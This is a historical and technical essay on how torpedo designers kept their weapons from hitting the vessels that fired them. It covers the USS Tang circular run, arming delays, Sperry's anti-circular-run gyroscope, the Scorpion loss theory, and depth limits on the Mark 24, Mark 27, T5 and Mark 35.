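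The arming delay measured distance run, which was a sensible way to protect the submarine from premature explosions. Most torpedoes ran straight, so a warhead that exploded on arming did so 200 or 450 yards from the submarine instead of beside it. Premature explosions were far more common than circular runs, and it would be unfair to call the delay a bad device because it failed against a circular run.

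### What a longer delay costs

A torpedo that hits its target before arming will not explode, so the arming distance is roughly the minimum firing range. On its last patrol, less than about two hours before it was lost, Tang fired three torpedoes from its stern tubes at a tanker and a transport, at ranges between 600 and 700 yards. One hit the tanker, which blew up, and another hit the transport. With a 700-yard arming distance, both would probably have struck without exploding. Tang's other shots that night, at 900 to 1,400 yards, would have been long enough for the torpedoes to arm.

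The arming delay increases the minimum firing range more when the target is approaching the submarine, because the target gets closer while the torpedo is arming. If a torpedo runs at 46 knots, the Mark 14's high speed, and a destroyer approaches at 30, the destroyer comes about 460 yards closer while the torpedo travels the 700 yards it needs to arm. The crew must therefore fire from at least about 1,160 yards away.

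| Arming distance | Widest circle with an unarmed first return | Shortest useful shot at the approaching destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 yards | 64 yards across | 330 yards |
| 450 yards | 143 yards across | 740 yards |
| 700 yards | 223 yards across | 1,160 yards |

This was a realistic danger, because just after Tang fired at the transport, a destroyer turned directly towards the submarine. Either Tang's third torpedo or shells from the Japanese escorts blew up the destroyer moments later. A submarine whose torpedoes need 1,160 yards to be useful cannot use them against a destroyer that is already closer.

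Firing from farther away also makes aiming harder, so giving up the closest shots meant losing some of the most accurate ones. If a crew misjudges a target's speed by one knot and fires a 29-knot torpedo across its path, the aim is off by 1/29 of the distance the torpedo runs, which is 7 yards after 200 yards and 24 yards after 700. A large cargo ship is long enough that a torpedo 24 yards off can still hit it, but crews also misjudged course and range, and the errors add up.

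A navy that relied on the arming delay alone to prevent losses like Tang's would have needed a very long one. A 1,000-yard delay would have ruled out even the shot Tang took, just before it was lost, at a crippled transport about 900 yards away, and it might still not have saved Tullibee.

### An unarmed torpedo is still a heavy object

Even if the arming delay keeps the warhead from exploding on a circular run, the torpedo may still hit the submarine. A Mark 14 weighed about 3,000 pounds and ran at up to 46 knots, the speed an object reaches after falling about 90 feet. The impact could damage a propeller, a rudder or a diving plane, and a submarine that can't control its depth may be lost without any explosion. The Grunion hypothesis depends on damage of this kind. In a torpedo driven by compressed air, the impact could also burst the air flask.

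Duds sometimes lodged in the hulls of Japanese ships but rarely did much more damage. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese oiler and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded, and the ship stayed afloat. A surface ship can survive a dud more easily than a submerged submarine can, since it has no depth to control and can often keep going with a flooded compartment. Still, an unarmed hit is far less destructive than the explosion that sank Tang. Its torpedo carried 570 pounds of Torpex, equivalent to about 850 pounds of TNT. The Navy estimated that the explosion destroyed at least 25 feet of the pressure hull on the port side and may have cut the hull in two.

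### Safe separation in current standards

Tang's exploder was meant to ensure what fuze engineers now call safe separation. A fuze is any device that controls when a weapon's main charge explodes, including a torpedo exploder. In *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, Fowler (1999) set down what Navy designers at China Lake, California, had learned over 30 years. He writes that the arming delay, set as a time or a distance travelled, must last until the weapon has left the "safe-separation envelope", the space around the launcher in which an accidental explosion would be dangerous.

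The envelope is a region around the launcher, so a designer who uses time or distance travelled to judge when the weapon has left it must assume a path for the weapon. The designer must often assume a path for the launcher too, since a pilot may turn away after releasing a bomb. If a torpedo circles within 100 yards of the ship, no arming delay is long enough to ensure that it arms outside the envelope.

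The main American standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316, and NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4187. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, date the current American version, Revision F, to 18 August 2017 and note that work on Revision G has begun. US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) is a one-page validation of Revision F. The current STANAG 4187 dates from June 2022 and goes with AOP-4187. NATO's *Safety, Arming and Functioning Systems (SAF Systems) Testing Requirements* (2017) covers the testing of fuzes designed under STANAG 4187.

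The American standard allows higher failure rates at later stages. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing by a US Army fuze engineer, gives the acceptable probability of arming as one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the tube, and one in 1,000 before safe separation. The limit for the warhead going off before safe separation is "as low as practical". Fuzes must also arm when they should. Fowler puts the required reliability at up to 99.5 percent and warns that making a device safer does not normally make it more reliable. The submariners who wanted a shorter arming distance had faced the same conflict between safety and reliability.

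By comparison, about one in 490 American submarine torpedoes is reported to have made a circular run. If each of those counted as arming before safe separation, the rate would be about twice the one-in-1,000 allowance. Whether they would count depends on what engineers include in the fault tree they use to check the allowance. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Tang's exploder had not failed, so the circular run would appear in the tree only if the engineers had included the steering.

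Fault trees are also the reason for requiring more than one safeguard. If an accident requires two independent failures, their probabilities multiply, so two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will both fail once in a million. Under a rule Redington describes, Army reviewers treat software's chance of failure as close to 100 percent, so a design can pass only if its other safeguards make an accident unlikely enough on their own.

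A device can have several safeguards that are not independent. The Mark 6 had two, the safety chamber around the detonator and the short circuit on the generator, but the same impeller released both. Anything that turned the impeller long enough, such as water flowing through an open torpedo tube, would remove both protections. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the draft of Revision F, which called for at least two independent safety features, designed so that a single cause was unlikely to defeat both. The draft also required designers to keep control of those features separate from the munition's other processes wherever technically possible, and to let a fuze arm only after it had sensed conditions that occur during and after launch.

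An exploder built to that draft would be much less likely than the Mark 6 to arm in storage or in the tube, but it might still have sunk Tang. Suppose one safety feature had needed the shock of launch and the other had needed the flow of water over a 200-yard run. Tang's torpedo had been launched and had run 200 yards, so both features would have released correctly. To protect the submarine, at least one of them would have had to respond to the turn.

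## How can a torpedo be disarmed when it turns back?

To come back, a torpedo must turn away from its intended course, and a gyroscope can measure its heading. An anti-circular-run device compares that heading with a reference course and stops or disarms the torpedo when the two differ by more than a set angle, called the bearing limit. The device is an interlock, like the arming delay, but it responds to turning instead of distance run.

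### What the limit guarantees

Let v be the torpedo's speed and θ the angle between its heading and the reference course. Its speed along the reference course is then

v cos θ,

which is positive as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. A torpedo that never turns more than 90 degrees from its reference course keeps moving forward along it, so it cannot return to its starting point by any route.

If a torpedo starts out on its reference course and its rudder jams, a 90-degree limit trips a quarter of the way round the circle, whether that circle is 100 yards across or 500. An arming delay protects the submarine only from tight circles. On the estimated circle for USS Tang's last torpedo, a 90-degree limit would have tripped about five seconds after firing, some seven seconds before the warhead armed. Even a 200-degree limit would have tripped before arming.

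The firing vessel also moves, and it could run into a torpedo travelling almost sideways across its path. Tang was making about six knots and its torpedo 29. A torpedo at that speed stays ahead of a ship following the reference course at six knots only if 29 cos θ is greater than 6, so θ, the torpedo's angle from that course, must stay below about 78 degrees. A faster ship needs a tighter limit, which is 46 degrees at 20 knots.

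### Sperry's second gyroscope

Torpedoes could run in circles even before they had gyroscopes. *The Submarine Torpedo Boat* gives an eyewitness account of some that made a complete circle and hit the side of the ship that fired them, and it reports no practicable remedy before the gyro. But the gyro also let crews set a torpedo to make a large turn after launch, and a fault during that turn could keep it turning.

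In *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, a patent filed in 1916 and granted in 1922, the American inventor Elmer Sperry proposed a device that would stop a torpedo automatically if its steering failed or it strayed too far from its course. The patent's main aim was accuracy, but Sperry also warned that a torpedo whose steering went wrong during a planned turn was "liable to turn through a complete circle" and hit the ship that fired it.

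Sperry's design places a second gyroscope beside the one that steers the torpedo. The second gyroscope carries a metal contact with an insulated section, and a brush on the torpedo's body rests on that section while the torpedo is near its course. If the torpedo turns too far, the brush slides onto the metal and completes a circuit. This activates an electromagnet that cuts the current to another electromagnet that had been holding the engine's throttle open, and a spring then closes the throttle.

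The length of the insulated stretch sets the bearing limit. Sperry gave no figure, writing only of "a given number of degrees". He designed the throttle to stay open only while current flows, so that a power failure would stop the torpedo.

He considered destroying or disabling the torpedo but preferred to stop its engine. Stopping the engine is enough if the torpedo loses speed before its warhead arms, because water must keep turning the impeller to arm an exploder like Tang's. If the warhead has already armed, a stopped torpedo can still explode when a ship runs into it. A device that might trip after the warhead arms must therefore also make the warhead safe.

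### Turns made on purpose

Suppose a crew sets a gyro angle of 100 degrees, as in Leavitt's example, and the device uses the final course as its reference. The torpedo is 100 degrees off course when it leaves the tube, so a 90-degree limit would stop it immediately. A 120-degree limit would let it leave, but would also let it turn 120 degrees past its final course, for a total of 220 degrees, and by then it would be on its way back.

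Sperry kept the limit narrow and delayed when it takes effect. A small stop blocks the first electromagnet, and a gear driven by the torpedo's machinery slowly moves the stop out of the way. The device cannot trip until the engine has made a set number of revolutions, by which time the planned turn should be over.

This delay must outlast the planned turn, but the device gives no protection until it ends, so it must end well before the torpedo could complete a circle. On a circle as tight as Tang's, a 100-degree turn takes about 91 yards and a full circle about 326, so a delay of 150 yards would work. Tang's torpedo had turned about 165 degrees by that distance, so the device would have tripped as soon as it became active. But the warhead armed at about 200 yards, and a torpedo running at 29 knots could easily coast the remaining 50. Stopping the engine might therefore not have kept the warhead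 from arming, although the torpedo would probably have lost much of its speed before it got back to the submarine.

Some torpedoes also turn on purpose late in the run. A patent by Dieter describes one that runs normally for a set distance and then steers in a rough circle, and homing torpedoes may circle while they search for a target. Sperry's device would stop either kind as soon as it began circling, because its limit is off at the start of the run and on for the rest. A homing torpedo that searches in circles needs a bearing limit that works on the way out and switches off when the search begins, so the limit gives no protection during the search.

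### When the limit relies on a faulty gyro

A second gyro takes up space and needs its own maintenance, so a designer could attach the safety contact to the steering gyro instead. This would still catch a jammed rudder, because the torpedo would turn while the gyro held its direction. It would miss a drifting gyro, because the steering gear would turn the torpedo to follow the gyro and the measured error would stay close to zero all the way round the circle.

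| Fault | Limit uses the steering gyro | Limit has an independent gyro |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder jams | Trips | Trips |
| Steering gyro drifts | Does not trip | Trips |
| Steering gyro stays locked to the torpedo | Trips only if the gyro angle exceeds the limit | Trips |

In the last row, the locked gyro shows a constant error equal to the gyro angle, however many circles the torpedo makes. If the crew had set a gyro angle of 20 degrees and the limit was 30, a safety contact on that gyro would never trip.

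Sperry's two gyros were not fully independent. One generator powered both, and he suggested a common lock to release both at launch. If that lock stuck, neither gyro could register a turn. If the generator winding driving the gyros failed but the one supplying the control circuits kept working, both gyros would run down and the throttle would stay open. The Mark 6 exploder had a similar weakness, since one impeller released both of its safety features.

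It is uncertain whether a limit that relied on the steering gyro would have saved Tang, because the Navy never established the mechanical cause. According to the U.S. Navy's 1957 textbook, the Mark 18 torpedo had a "run-down" gyro, in which compressed air spun the wheel at the start and the wheel then coasted for the rest of the run. A contact on that gyro would have detected the turn if the rudder had jammed, but probably not if the gyro itself had failed. Only a limit with an independent gyro can be counted on to have tripped.

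### From patent to service

Sperry's proposed device had not become standard equipment on American submarine torpedoes when Tang was lost. In January 1949, nearly 33 years after he applied for the patent, the U.S. Navy wrote in its report on Tang that the Bureau of Ordnance was still developing a device to prevent circular runs.

One possible reason for the delay is that circular runs were rare and any safety device would sometimes stop a good torpedo. Suppose a device did this once in 100 shots. At the reported wartime rate of one circular run in 490 shots, the Navy would have wasted about five good torpedoes for each circular run it stopped, and more than 70 for each submarine it saved. That still seems worthwhile, but during the war the Navy was short of torpedoes, had more frequent faults to fix, and did not yet know how Tang had sunk.

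Some popular accounts claim that the destroyer-launched Mark 15 had an earlier safeguard, collars to prevent circular runs, which the submarine-launched Mark 14 never received. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. It is hard to trace to a Navy document, and it is unclear what the collars were or how they worked. The U.S. Navy's textbook gives some reason for doubt, because it calls the steering mechanisms of all non-homing torpedoes "similar, if not exactly the same". However, a collar might have been a separate fitting, and the Navy would have had a reason to treat the two torpedoes differently. Older destroyers could swing their tubes towards the target, as the U.S. Navy notes, so their torpedoes needed smaller turns after launch and could have worked with a narrower limit on turning.

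The evidence is better for homing torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League lists anti-circular-run devices among the safety features added to some of the new homing weapons of the 1940s, but doesn't specify which weapons had them. According to an essay on NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, the specification for the post-war Mark 35 included an "anti-circular feature" to keep the torpedo from turning back on the vessel that launched it. General Electric developed the Mark 35 for the Navy, and NavWeaps reports that about 400 were built between 1949, the year of the Tang report, and 1952.

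It is unclear how the Mark 35's device worked or at what angle. The torpedo's designers had to allow large turns, because a crew could set it to circle left or right in search of a target. Work on such devices continued after production of the Mark 35 ended. Harry Ellerman applied for a patent on an "anti-circular run device" in July 1953 and received it in 1960. His patent cites Sperry's.

By 1961 a device of this kind was in service on the Mark 37, the homing torpedo that replaced the Mark 35. An accident aboard an American submarine that year showed how it worked.

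### Hot runs

A torpedo makes a hot run when its engine or motor starts while the torpedo is still inside the vessel. In early 1961, the crew of the missile submarine USS Abraham Lincoln was testing a Mark 37 on its storage rack. Someone had plugged the test cable in upside down. When they switched on the test set, the current set off the small charges that activated the torpedo's battery, and the motor started. The motor broke the locks on the propellers and kept gaining speed.

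The submarine's weapons officer later described the accident for the Naval Submarine League. The crew worried that the battery, which was heating up only inches from the warhead, might make the warhead "cook off", meaning explode from the heat. They also worried that the motor might fly apart, because there was no water to slow the propellers.

The crew first tried to stop it by turning the submarine. The torpedo's anti-circular-run switch responded to a difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction held by its gyro. A torpedo on a rack turns with the submarine, so a large enough change of course should have had the same effect on the switch as a circular run.

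It did not work, because the gyro was still caged, or locked to the torpedo's body. The gyro and torpedo turned together, so the switch registered no difference. The crew then turned the gyro with a hand crank on the test set. That tripped the switch, which shut off the motor. They removed the exploder, loaded the torpedo into a tube and fired it into the Norwegian Sea.

This accident confirms that a locked gyro disables the limit. It also shows that the switch responded the same way whether the torpedo was circling in the sea or a sailor was turning its gyro by hand. That was useful to Lincoln's crew, who needed to shut off a motor that was never meant to start there, but it was an indirect method, since the switch was designed to stop circular runs.

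The older Mark 14 had a more direct safeguard against accidental starts. The U.S. Navy describes a governor that used centrifugal force to close an air valve, stopping the engine before it reached a dangerous speed. Because the governor responded to engine speed, it did not depend on a working gyro or a turn by the submarine.

An extra safeguard made the Mark 35 less reliable because it depended on an extra step by the crew. The torpedo's battery needed sea water to produce power, and a switch on the battery section prevented accidental activation. A second switch elsewhere set the whole torpedo to ready or safe, and destroyer crews had to set both by hand when they loaded a tube. According to NavWeaps, crews kept forgetting the battery switch, and the torpedoes failed to run. After the designers removed that switch, apparent equipment failures fell sharply.

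### USS Scorpion

Turning a submarine to stop a torpedo is best known from a theory about USS Scorpion, a nuclear submarine that sank southwest of the Azores on 22 May 1968 with 99 men aboard. According to the theory, one of Scorpion's Mark 37 torpedoes started inside the submarine, and the captain ordered a U-turn to trip the torpedo's anti-circular-run device, but the torpedo exploded before the turn could save the crew.

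The U.S. Naval Institute traces the theory to technical advisers, led by John Craven, who assisted the Navy's court of inquiry. From underwater recordings of the sinking, the advisers concluded that Scorpion was heading east at the first explosion, although it had been sailing west to Norfolk, Virginia. They estimated the blast was equivalent to at least 30 pounds of TNT. A U-turn to disarm a torpedo would explain the change of direction.

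Scorpion's history gave the theory some support. On 5 December 1967, less than six months before the loss, a Mark 37 started by accident in one of the submarine's tubes, and the crew got rid of it by firing it. Scorpion was carrying 14 Mark 37s on its last voyage. Investigators suggested that a short circuit in the test equipment activated a battery while the crew was making the torpedoes safe before returning to port.

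That suggestion closely resembles the accident on Lincoln, where a torpedo started by test equipment still had its gyro locked, so turning the submarine had no effect. This is a problem for the theory, because if the same thing happened on Scorpion, a U-turn would have been useless, though its captain might have ordered one anyway. However, the Navy had modified the torpedo since 1961, so it may not have behaved exactly the same way.

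Lincoln's weapons officer argued against the theory because the Navy had developed this fix seven years before Scorpion sank. But Scorpion had a hot run in 1967, so the fix had not prevented every accidental start.

The acoustic evidence for the U-turn is weak. In *Rebutting Conjecture SCORPION Reversed Course Just Before Being Lost*, the acoustic analyst Bruce Rule (2013) explained how the advisers had inferred an eastward heading. A hydrophone in the Canary Islands, southeast of Scorpion, picked up each sound about 3 minutes and 11 seconds before an array off Newfoundland, to the northwest, because the hydrophone was 155 nautical miles closer to the submarine. If Scorpion had moved east between sounds, the gap between arrival times would have grown.

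The advisers thought that the gap had grown by two seconds over 111.6 seconds. That would have required Scorpion to move about 4,900 feet east at an average speed of 26 knots. On 18 July 1968, analysts remeasured the recordings with more precise equipment and found that the sounds spanned 111.56 seconds at one station and 111.6 at the other. The 0.04-second difference corresponds to about 100 feet of movement and is smaller than the measurement error. Rule writes that the person who had proposed the U-turn received the corrected figures that night, but that the court never acknowledged them.

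Rule overstates how exact the agreement is. The first two sounds were 101.22 seconds apart at the Canary Islands and 101.5 off Newfoundland, a difference of 0.28 seconds. That would correspond to roughly 700 feet of movement, still far short of 4,900.

Rule also identified the first of these sounds as the hull collapsing at a depth of 1,530 feet. If that is right, the recordings used to infer a change of course came from wreckage already sinking. They could not show the submarine's earlier heading, and Rule accepts that no known acoustic data could. His analysis removes the main evidence for a U-turn but does not prove that Scorpion never made one.

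The condition of the wreck is another reason to doubt a torpedo explosion. Two admirals pointed out to the court that photographs showed no torpedo damage to the hull and no deformed torpedo tubes. Lincoln's weapons officer argued that one exploding warhead would have set off the others, and that the 21 conventional torpedoes he assumed were aboard held almost four tons of explosive. Yet the wreck was fairly intact. He ruled out a partial explosion because he believed "low order" detonations occur only in nuclear weapons, but conventional explosives can also detonate incompletely. A partial explosion would fit the lighter damage better than a full one, but it would still have to leave the torpedo room and its tubes largely undamaged.

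There are several other explanations for Scorpion's loss. Lincoln's weapons officer thought the stern planes, the control surfaces that help a submarine hold its depth, had jammed in the dive position. He calculated that Scorpion, at 30 knots and pointing 30 degrees down, would have sunk from 300 feet to its crush depth in 30 seconds. Rule attributed the loss to two explosions of hydrogen from the main battery, almost 22 minutes before the hull collapsed. A Navy team that studied the wreck in 1969 also considered a battery explosion most likely. It examined fragments of the battery, including covers torn off from the inside, but did not expect conclusive evidence ever to emerge.

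The court of inquiry met before and after searchers found the wreck but did not determine the cause either time. It considered the battery explanation possible but "not probable". In 2018, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* still described the cause as a mystery.

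## How were homing torpedoes kept away from their own side?

A bearing limit does little once a homing torpedo starts searching, because the torpedo has to turn to find a ship and follow it. Designers therefore limited the seeker by switching it off at certain depths or keeping it from steering until the torpedo had run some distance from the launcher.

The safety requirement that the Naval Submarine League describes covered both the launcher and other friendly vessels, and how designers met it depended on the launcher. When an aircraft hunts a submerged submarine, friendly vessels are on the surface and the target is below, while the positions are reversed when a submarine attacks an escort. The seekers of the 1940s could not distinguish a friendly propeller from a hostile one, but a pressure gauge can easily distinguish a depth of 20 feet from 100. Designers used depth and distance in place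 of the ship's identity, which worked as long as friendly vessels stayed where the designers expected them.

### The Mark 24's ceiling

If the air-dropped Mark 24 rose above a depth of about 40 feet while pursuing a sound, its depth gauge and pendulum took over again from the hydrophones. Few ships reach that deep. An escort carrier, for example, drew about 25 feet, so the torpedo, which exploded only on contact, should have passed harmlessly underneath.

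The League gives two slightly different descriptions of the ceiling. In one, a switch disables the homing system, and in the other, only the depth control changes. If the second is right, the left and right hydrophones could still steer, and the torpedo could follow a ship from below until its battery ran down. The Navy had asked for a battery life of 5 to 15 minutes. Following from below would explain how a Mark 24 could chase HMS Biter without sinking it, but the surviving account is too brief to check this.

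The ceiling shared a weakness with Sperry's paired gyroscopes, because the same depth gauge held the torpedo at its running depth and triggered the ceiling. If the gauge read 30 feet too deep, the torpedo could rise to 10 feet before the ceiling took effect. The rest of the depth control had to work too. The Mark 41, a later air-dropped torpedo, could jump out of the water if its pitch sensor was set wrongly. NavWeaps reports that one leapt over the 38-foot torpedo retrieval boat.

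Because of the ceiling, the Mark 24 could not attack a submarine on the surface. In mid-1943, just as the torpedo entered service, the German command was fitting U-boats with more anti-aircraft guns and having them stay on the surface and fight when aircraft surprised them. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, counts eighteen occasions in July when U-boats reported driving aircraft off. The Germans had other reasons for the tactic, but it also put the U-boats out of the Mark 24's reach, so aircrews had to use guns, bombs or depth charges until the U-boat dived. The tactic soon stopped working, and U-boats made only six such reports in August and September combined.

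Shallow targets were still a problem decades later. Later versions of the Mark 46, which entered service in 1966, could search from 50 to 1,500 feet deep, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Post-WWII Air-Launched/Lightweight Torpedoes*. NavWeaps lists a 1970 change to the torpedo's logic to improve performance against slow submarines and those at periscope depth. A safety ceiling may not have been the cause, since surface echoes can also confuse an active seeker.

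A friendly submarine below 40 feet got no protection from the ceiling at all.

### The Mark 27's floor

The Mark 27 was designed for submarines to use against the escorts hunting them. Its first version was a Mark 24 with as few changes as possible. Wooden rails made the 19-inch body fit a 21-inch torpedo tube, and new controls let it start up and swim out under its own power. A floor switch replaced the ceiling switch, so the torpedo could pursue targets only above a set depth. The submarine was supposed to stay below that depth.

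Changing one switch therefore reversed which vessels were safe. A Mark 24 fired from a submerged submarine could have attacked that submarine, and a Mark 27 dropped from an aircraft could have attacked the nearest friendly destroyer. The floor also did not protect a submarine that fired a Mark 27 while surfaced, because the submarine would have been in the same layer of water as the target. Tang was on the surface at night when its crew fired their last torpedo.

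American submarines fired 106 Mark 27s at escorts. Thirty-three (31 percent) hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine. That is a good record for a 12-knot torpedo, but hits on escorts do not measure how well the floor protected the submarines. To judge that, the Navy would have needed to know how often a torpedo turned back and started down towards its own submarine before the switch cut in. A submerged crew had little chance of noticing this, and some of the 73 recorded misses may have been such cases.

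The lack of any known loss doesn't show that the floor switch worked either, because there were too few shots to rule out a serious risk. Other precautions, such as moving slowly and quietly, also protected the crews. A fair test would have compared practice torpedoes with and without the floor switch, fired from a submarine that let them come back.

### The T5's straight run

The German T5 ran at a set depth and steered only left and right. U-boats often fired it from the surface, where they were at the same depth as the target, so its designers relied on distance to protect the U-boat. They gave the torpedo an enabling run, a straight first leg during which the seeker could not steer it.

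Sources disagree about the length of this run. WW2DB gives 400 metres and describes it as a safeguard for the submarine. *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British wartime intelligence summary, estimated about 700 yards (640 metres). *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis, inferred 500 metres from a firing table recovered from a U-boat scuttled off India, but also put the duration at 30 seconds. A torpedo at 24.5 knots covers only about 380 metres in that time, so the 400-metre figure fits the duration best.

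At 24 knots, or 12.3 metres a second, the torpedo covered 400 metres in about 32 seconds. A U-boat 400 metres behind it could well have been within the seeker's range when the seeker came on, if the U-boat was as noisy as an escort. The usual figure for that range is 450 metres against a ship moving at 15 knots, though British intelligence put it at about 300 yards (270 metres). When the Americans tested captured T5s against a destroyer escort at 16 knots, the torpedo steered straight for the ship when its seeker came on at 600 yards (about 550 metres), and on one run it turned towards the ship from about 1,500 yards (1,370 metres).

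The direction in which the seeker listened protected the U-boat much more than the distance did. In June 1944 the US Navy captured U-505 with two T5s aboard. Each torpedo had two hydrophones in its nose, in rubber horns that pointed 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The seeker's response to sound from directly astern was 42 decibels below its maximum. A forward-facing seeker picks up less noise from the torpedo's own propellers, and also from the U-boat, which is behind the torpedo on a straight run.

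The American analysts assumed that sound pressure falls in proportion to distance. On that assumption, the range at which the seeker could detect a ship directly astern was

r(astern) = r(best direction) / 10^(42/20) ≈ r(best direction) / 126.

When the torpedo pointed away from the U-boat, a seeker's range of 450 metres shrank to less than 4 metres, and even 1,500 yards shrank to 12 yards. The U-boat was therefore safe at almost any speed as long as the torpedo kept pointing away from it. The straight run gave the torpedo time to leave the tube, finish any turn the crew had set and put the U-boat behind it before the seeker came on.

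This protection ended if the torpedo turned around, and one of its settings made that likely. Before firing, the crew set a switch to NS for shots from behind the target or WS for shots from ahead. On NS, a torpedo that lost the sound for several seconds went back to its gyro course. On WS, it kept turning in its tightest circle until it picked up a target again, because a torpedo fired from ahead often missed the ship's stern on the first pass and would have left the ship behind if it had straightened out.

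The torpedo circled at 22 knots with a radius of 80 yards, completing a lap about every 41 seconds. About 17 seconds after it started turning off course, one of its hydrophones would point straight back towards the U-boat. A brief noise soon after the seeker came on could start such a turn. The American analysts thought the Germans had added the NS setting because they feared such false starts.

WS also seems to have been the standard setting for emergencies. *Current Order No. 63* (1943) required U-boats to keep torpedoes ready at night for surprise encounters, T5s if possible. The English translation instructs the crew to set the steering to "West-South", almost certainly a translator's guess at WS. The setting suited an escort heading straight for the U-boat, but it was the riskier one for the U-boat if the torpedo lost its target.

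The enabling run also made the T5 useless as a homing weapon at short range. The German firing table required the target's propellers to be at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when the seeker came on, so that the forward-facing hydrophones would be sure to pick them up. The straight run was 500 metres, so the minimum range to a stationary ship was 700 metres. An escort approaching head-on at 15 knots would come about 300 metres closer during the run, so the crew had to fire from at least about 1,000 metres. The Germans wanted the T5 for sudden clashes with escorts, but an approaching escort first seen at 800 metres was already too close. British intelligence believed that crews could switch off the seeker and fire the T5 as an ordinary straight-running torpedo, which would have let them attack at that range without homing.

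### Diving out of the way

The T5 could not follow a target downwards, so the crew could protect themselves by diving well below the torpedo. WW2DB describes standing orders to dive to 60 metres after firing and stop the engines. *Current Order No. 67* (1944), which covered attacks made by sound alone, required a dive to at least 50 metres directly after firing and a speed of no more than 3 knots when firing a T5. The two depths probably come from different orders.

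Speed mattered for two reasons. A slower U-boat made less noise, and if it was following the torpedo's course, it was also farther behind when the seeker came on. The American analysis found that the T5's range against a ship at 7 knots was about a fifth of its range at 15. If a U-boat made about as much noise as a surface ship at the same speed, the distances were roughly these:

| U-boat's speed | Distance behind the torpedo when the seeker comes on | Range of a seeker pointing at the U-boat |
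|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 150 metres | 450 metres |
| 7 knots | 280 metres | 90 metres |
| 3 knots | 350 metres | Less than 90 metres |

By these figures, a U-boat at 3 knots would have been safe even if the torpedo had turned to face it. But the analysts warned that the real range could differ by a factor of three, depending on the ship and the water, and a captain had no way to measure it. Diving protected the crew if keeping quiet failed. Order No. 63 set the T5's depth at 4 metres, so a torpedo steering for a U-boat at 60 metres would pass far above it.

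A U-boat crew had little time to get clear of its own torpedo. If a T5 began to circle as soon as its seeker came on, it would take about 20 seconds to turn round and slightly over 30 to run back, so it could arrive about a minute and a half after firing. A surfaced U-boat needed roughly half a minute to get under water, and longer to reach 60 metres. The extra anti-aircraft guns fitted in 1943 probably added another quarter of a minute to the dive, according to OP-20-G, which calls the increase unacceptable.

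Unlike a floor switch, which works automatically, a dive has to be ordered. Order No. 63 required the watch officer to order a crash dive if he fired a torpedo while the captain was not on the bridge. But in September 1943 the German command directed that the crew not be told the limits of the T5's effectiveness, so some men may have practised the dive without knowing what it was for. The dive also couldn't protect a crew from a torpedo they had not meant to fire. Order No. 63 mentions a short circuit that seems to have set off the firing gear of a T5, and it required crews to keep the tubes secured until they were needed.

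Once the U-boat was at 60 metres with its engines stopped, its crew could not see the target, line up another shot or move away from the other escorts. They had to judge the result by ear, but T5s sometimes exploded in a ship's wake or at the end of their run. In January 1945 the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported a hit rate of 43 percent. The American analysts counted 51 probable hits by the end of the war, which would be about 8 percent of the roughly 650 T5s that U-boats are usually estimated to have fired. The American count was incomplete and crews had other reasons to exaggerate, but diving straight after each shot must have made false claims harder to detect.

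### Keeping friendly ships out of the area

Diving protected only the U-boat that had fired. A second U-boat running fast on the surface near the same convoy could attract a T5 just as an escort could. Order No. 63 forbade crews to fire at a U-boat unless they had definitely identified it as an enemy. The rule covered aiming, but a T5 could run about 6,000 yards and home on any loud ship it passed.

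The Allies also had a broader rule that aircraft working with surface ships against submarines should not drop the Mark 24. Together with the ceiling, this gave friendly ships two safeguards that were unlikely to fail for the same reason. A faulty depth gauge did no harm if no ship was nearby, and the ceiling still protected a ship the aircrew didn't know about. The rule probably also prevented some wasted torpedoes, because a fast destroyer is much louder than a slow submarine and could have drawn the Mark 24 away from its target.

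The rule also kept aircraft from using the Mark 24 torpedo in some of the best conditions for it, when escorts were already tracking a U-boat. The Mark 24 accounted for about 15 percent of the submarines sunk by aircraft from May 1943 to the end of the war. Nobody can say how much higher that share would have been without the rule, or how many more Allied ships would have been hit by one, as Biter was.

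### When the target is at the same depth

A depth ceiling still protected surface ships after the war. The Mark 32, an active homing torpedo, went over the side of a ship and circled hard to the left until it picked up an echo. The ceiling kept it from attacking the ship that launched it.

Protecting submarines became harder when the US Navy wanted them to sink other submerged submarines, because a floor that protects everything below 100 feet also protects an enemy at 200 feet. The Mark 27 Mod 4, which entered service in 1949, could attack submerged submarines, so the firing submarine could no longer rely on being underwater for safety. The Mod 3 had already added a gyro to keep the torpedo on a straight run before it began searching, but Western Electric finished only six before the war ended.

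The Mark 35, which both ships and submarines carried, combined the earlier limits. The crew could set the course and distance of the enabling run, and a ceiling and a floor for the search. The ship's fire control system sent the final settings through a cable that was cut as the torpedo left the tube. A destroyer could set a ceiling well below its keel. A submarine at 300 feet hunting another at 150 could set a floor at 250. If both submarines were at 200 feet, no depth limit could separate them, so the crew had to rely on the enabling run and the anti-circular feature.

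The depth limits let a submarine hide above the ceiling or below the floor, and the enabling run gave it time to evade. In fleet trials of the Mark 35 in the early 1950s, the submarine USS Manta could hear the noisy torpedo almost from launch and begin evading before the seeker turned on. Manta was limited to 9 knots under water and the torpedo ran at 27, so Manta could move one yard for every three yards of the enabling run. The Mark 43, which General Electric designed to have similar acoustic characteristics, could detect a submarine at roughly 800 yards. If the Mark 35 had the same range, an enabling run of more than 2,400 yards gave Manta time to move beyond detection range of the point where the search began. A shorter run would have made escape harder, but the seeker would have turned on closer to the firing ship.

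The evaluators thought the results were poor compared with earlier trials, although the torpedo performed almost exactly as it had before under the same conditions. Most of the earlier targets had been stationary, so nobody had seen how a target could use the time. The Naval Submarine League's *Torpedoes in the Cold War II* calls the Mark 35 enormously complicated and expensive, and uses it as an example of trying to do too much too soon.

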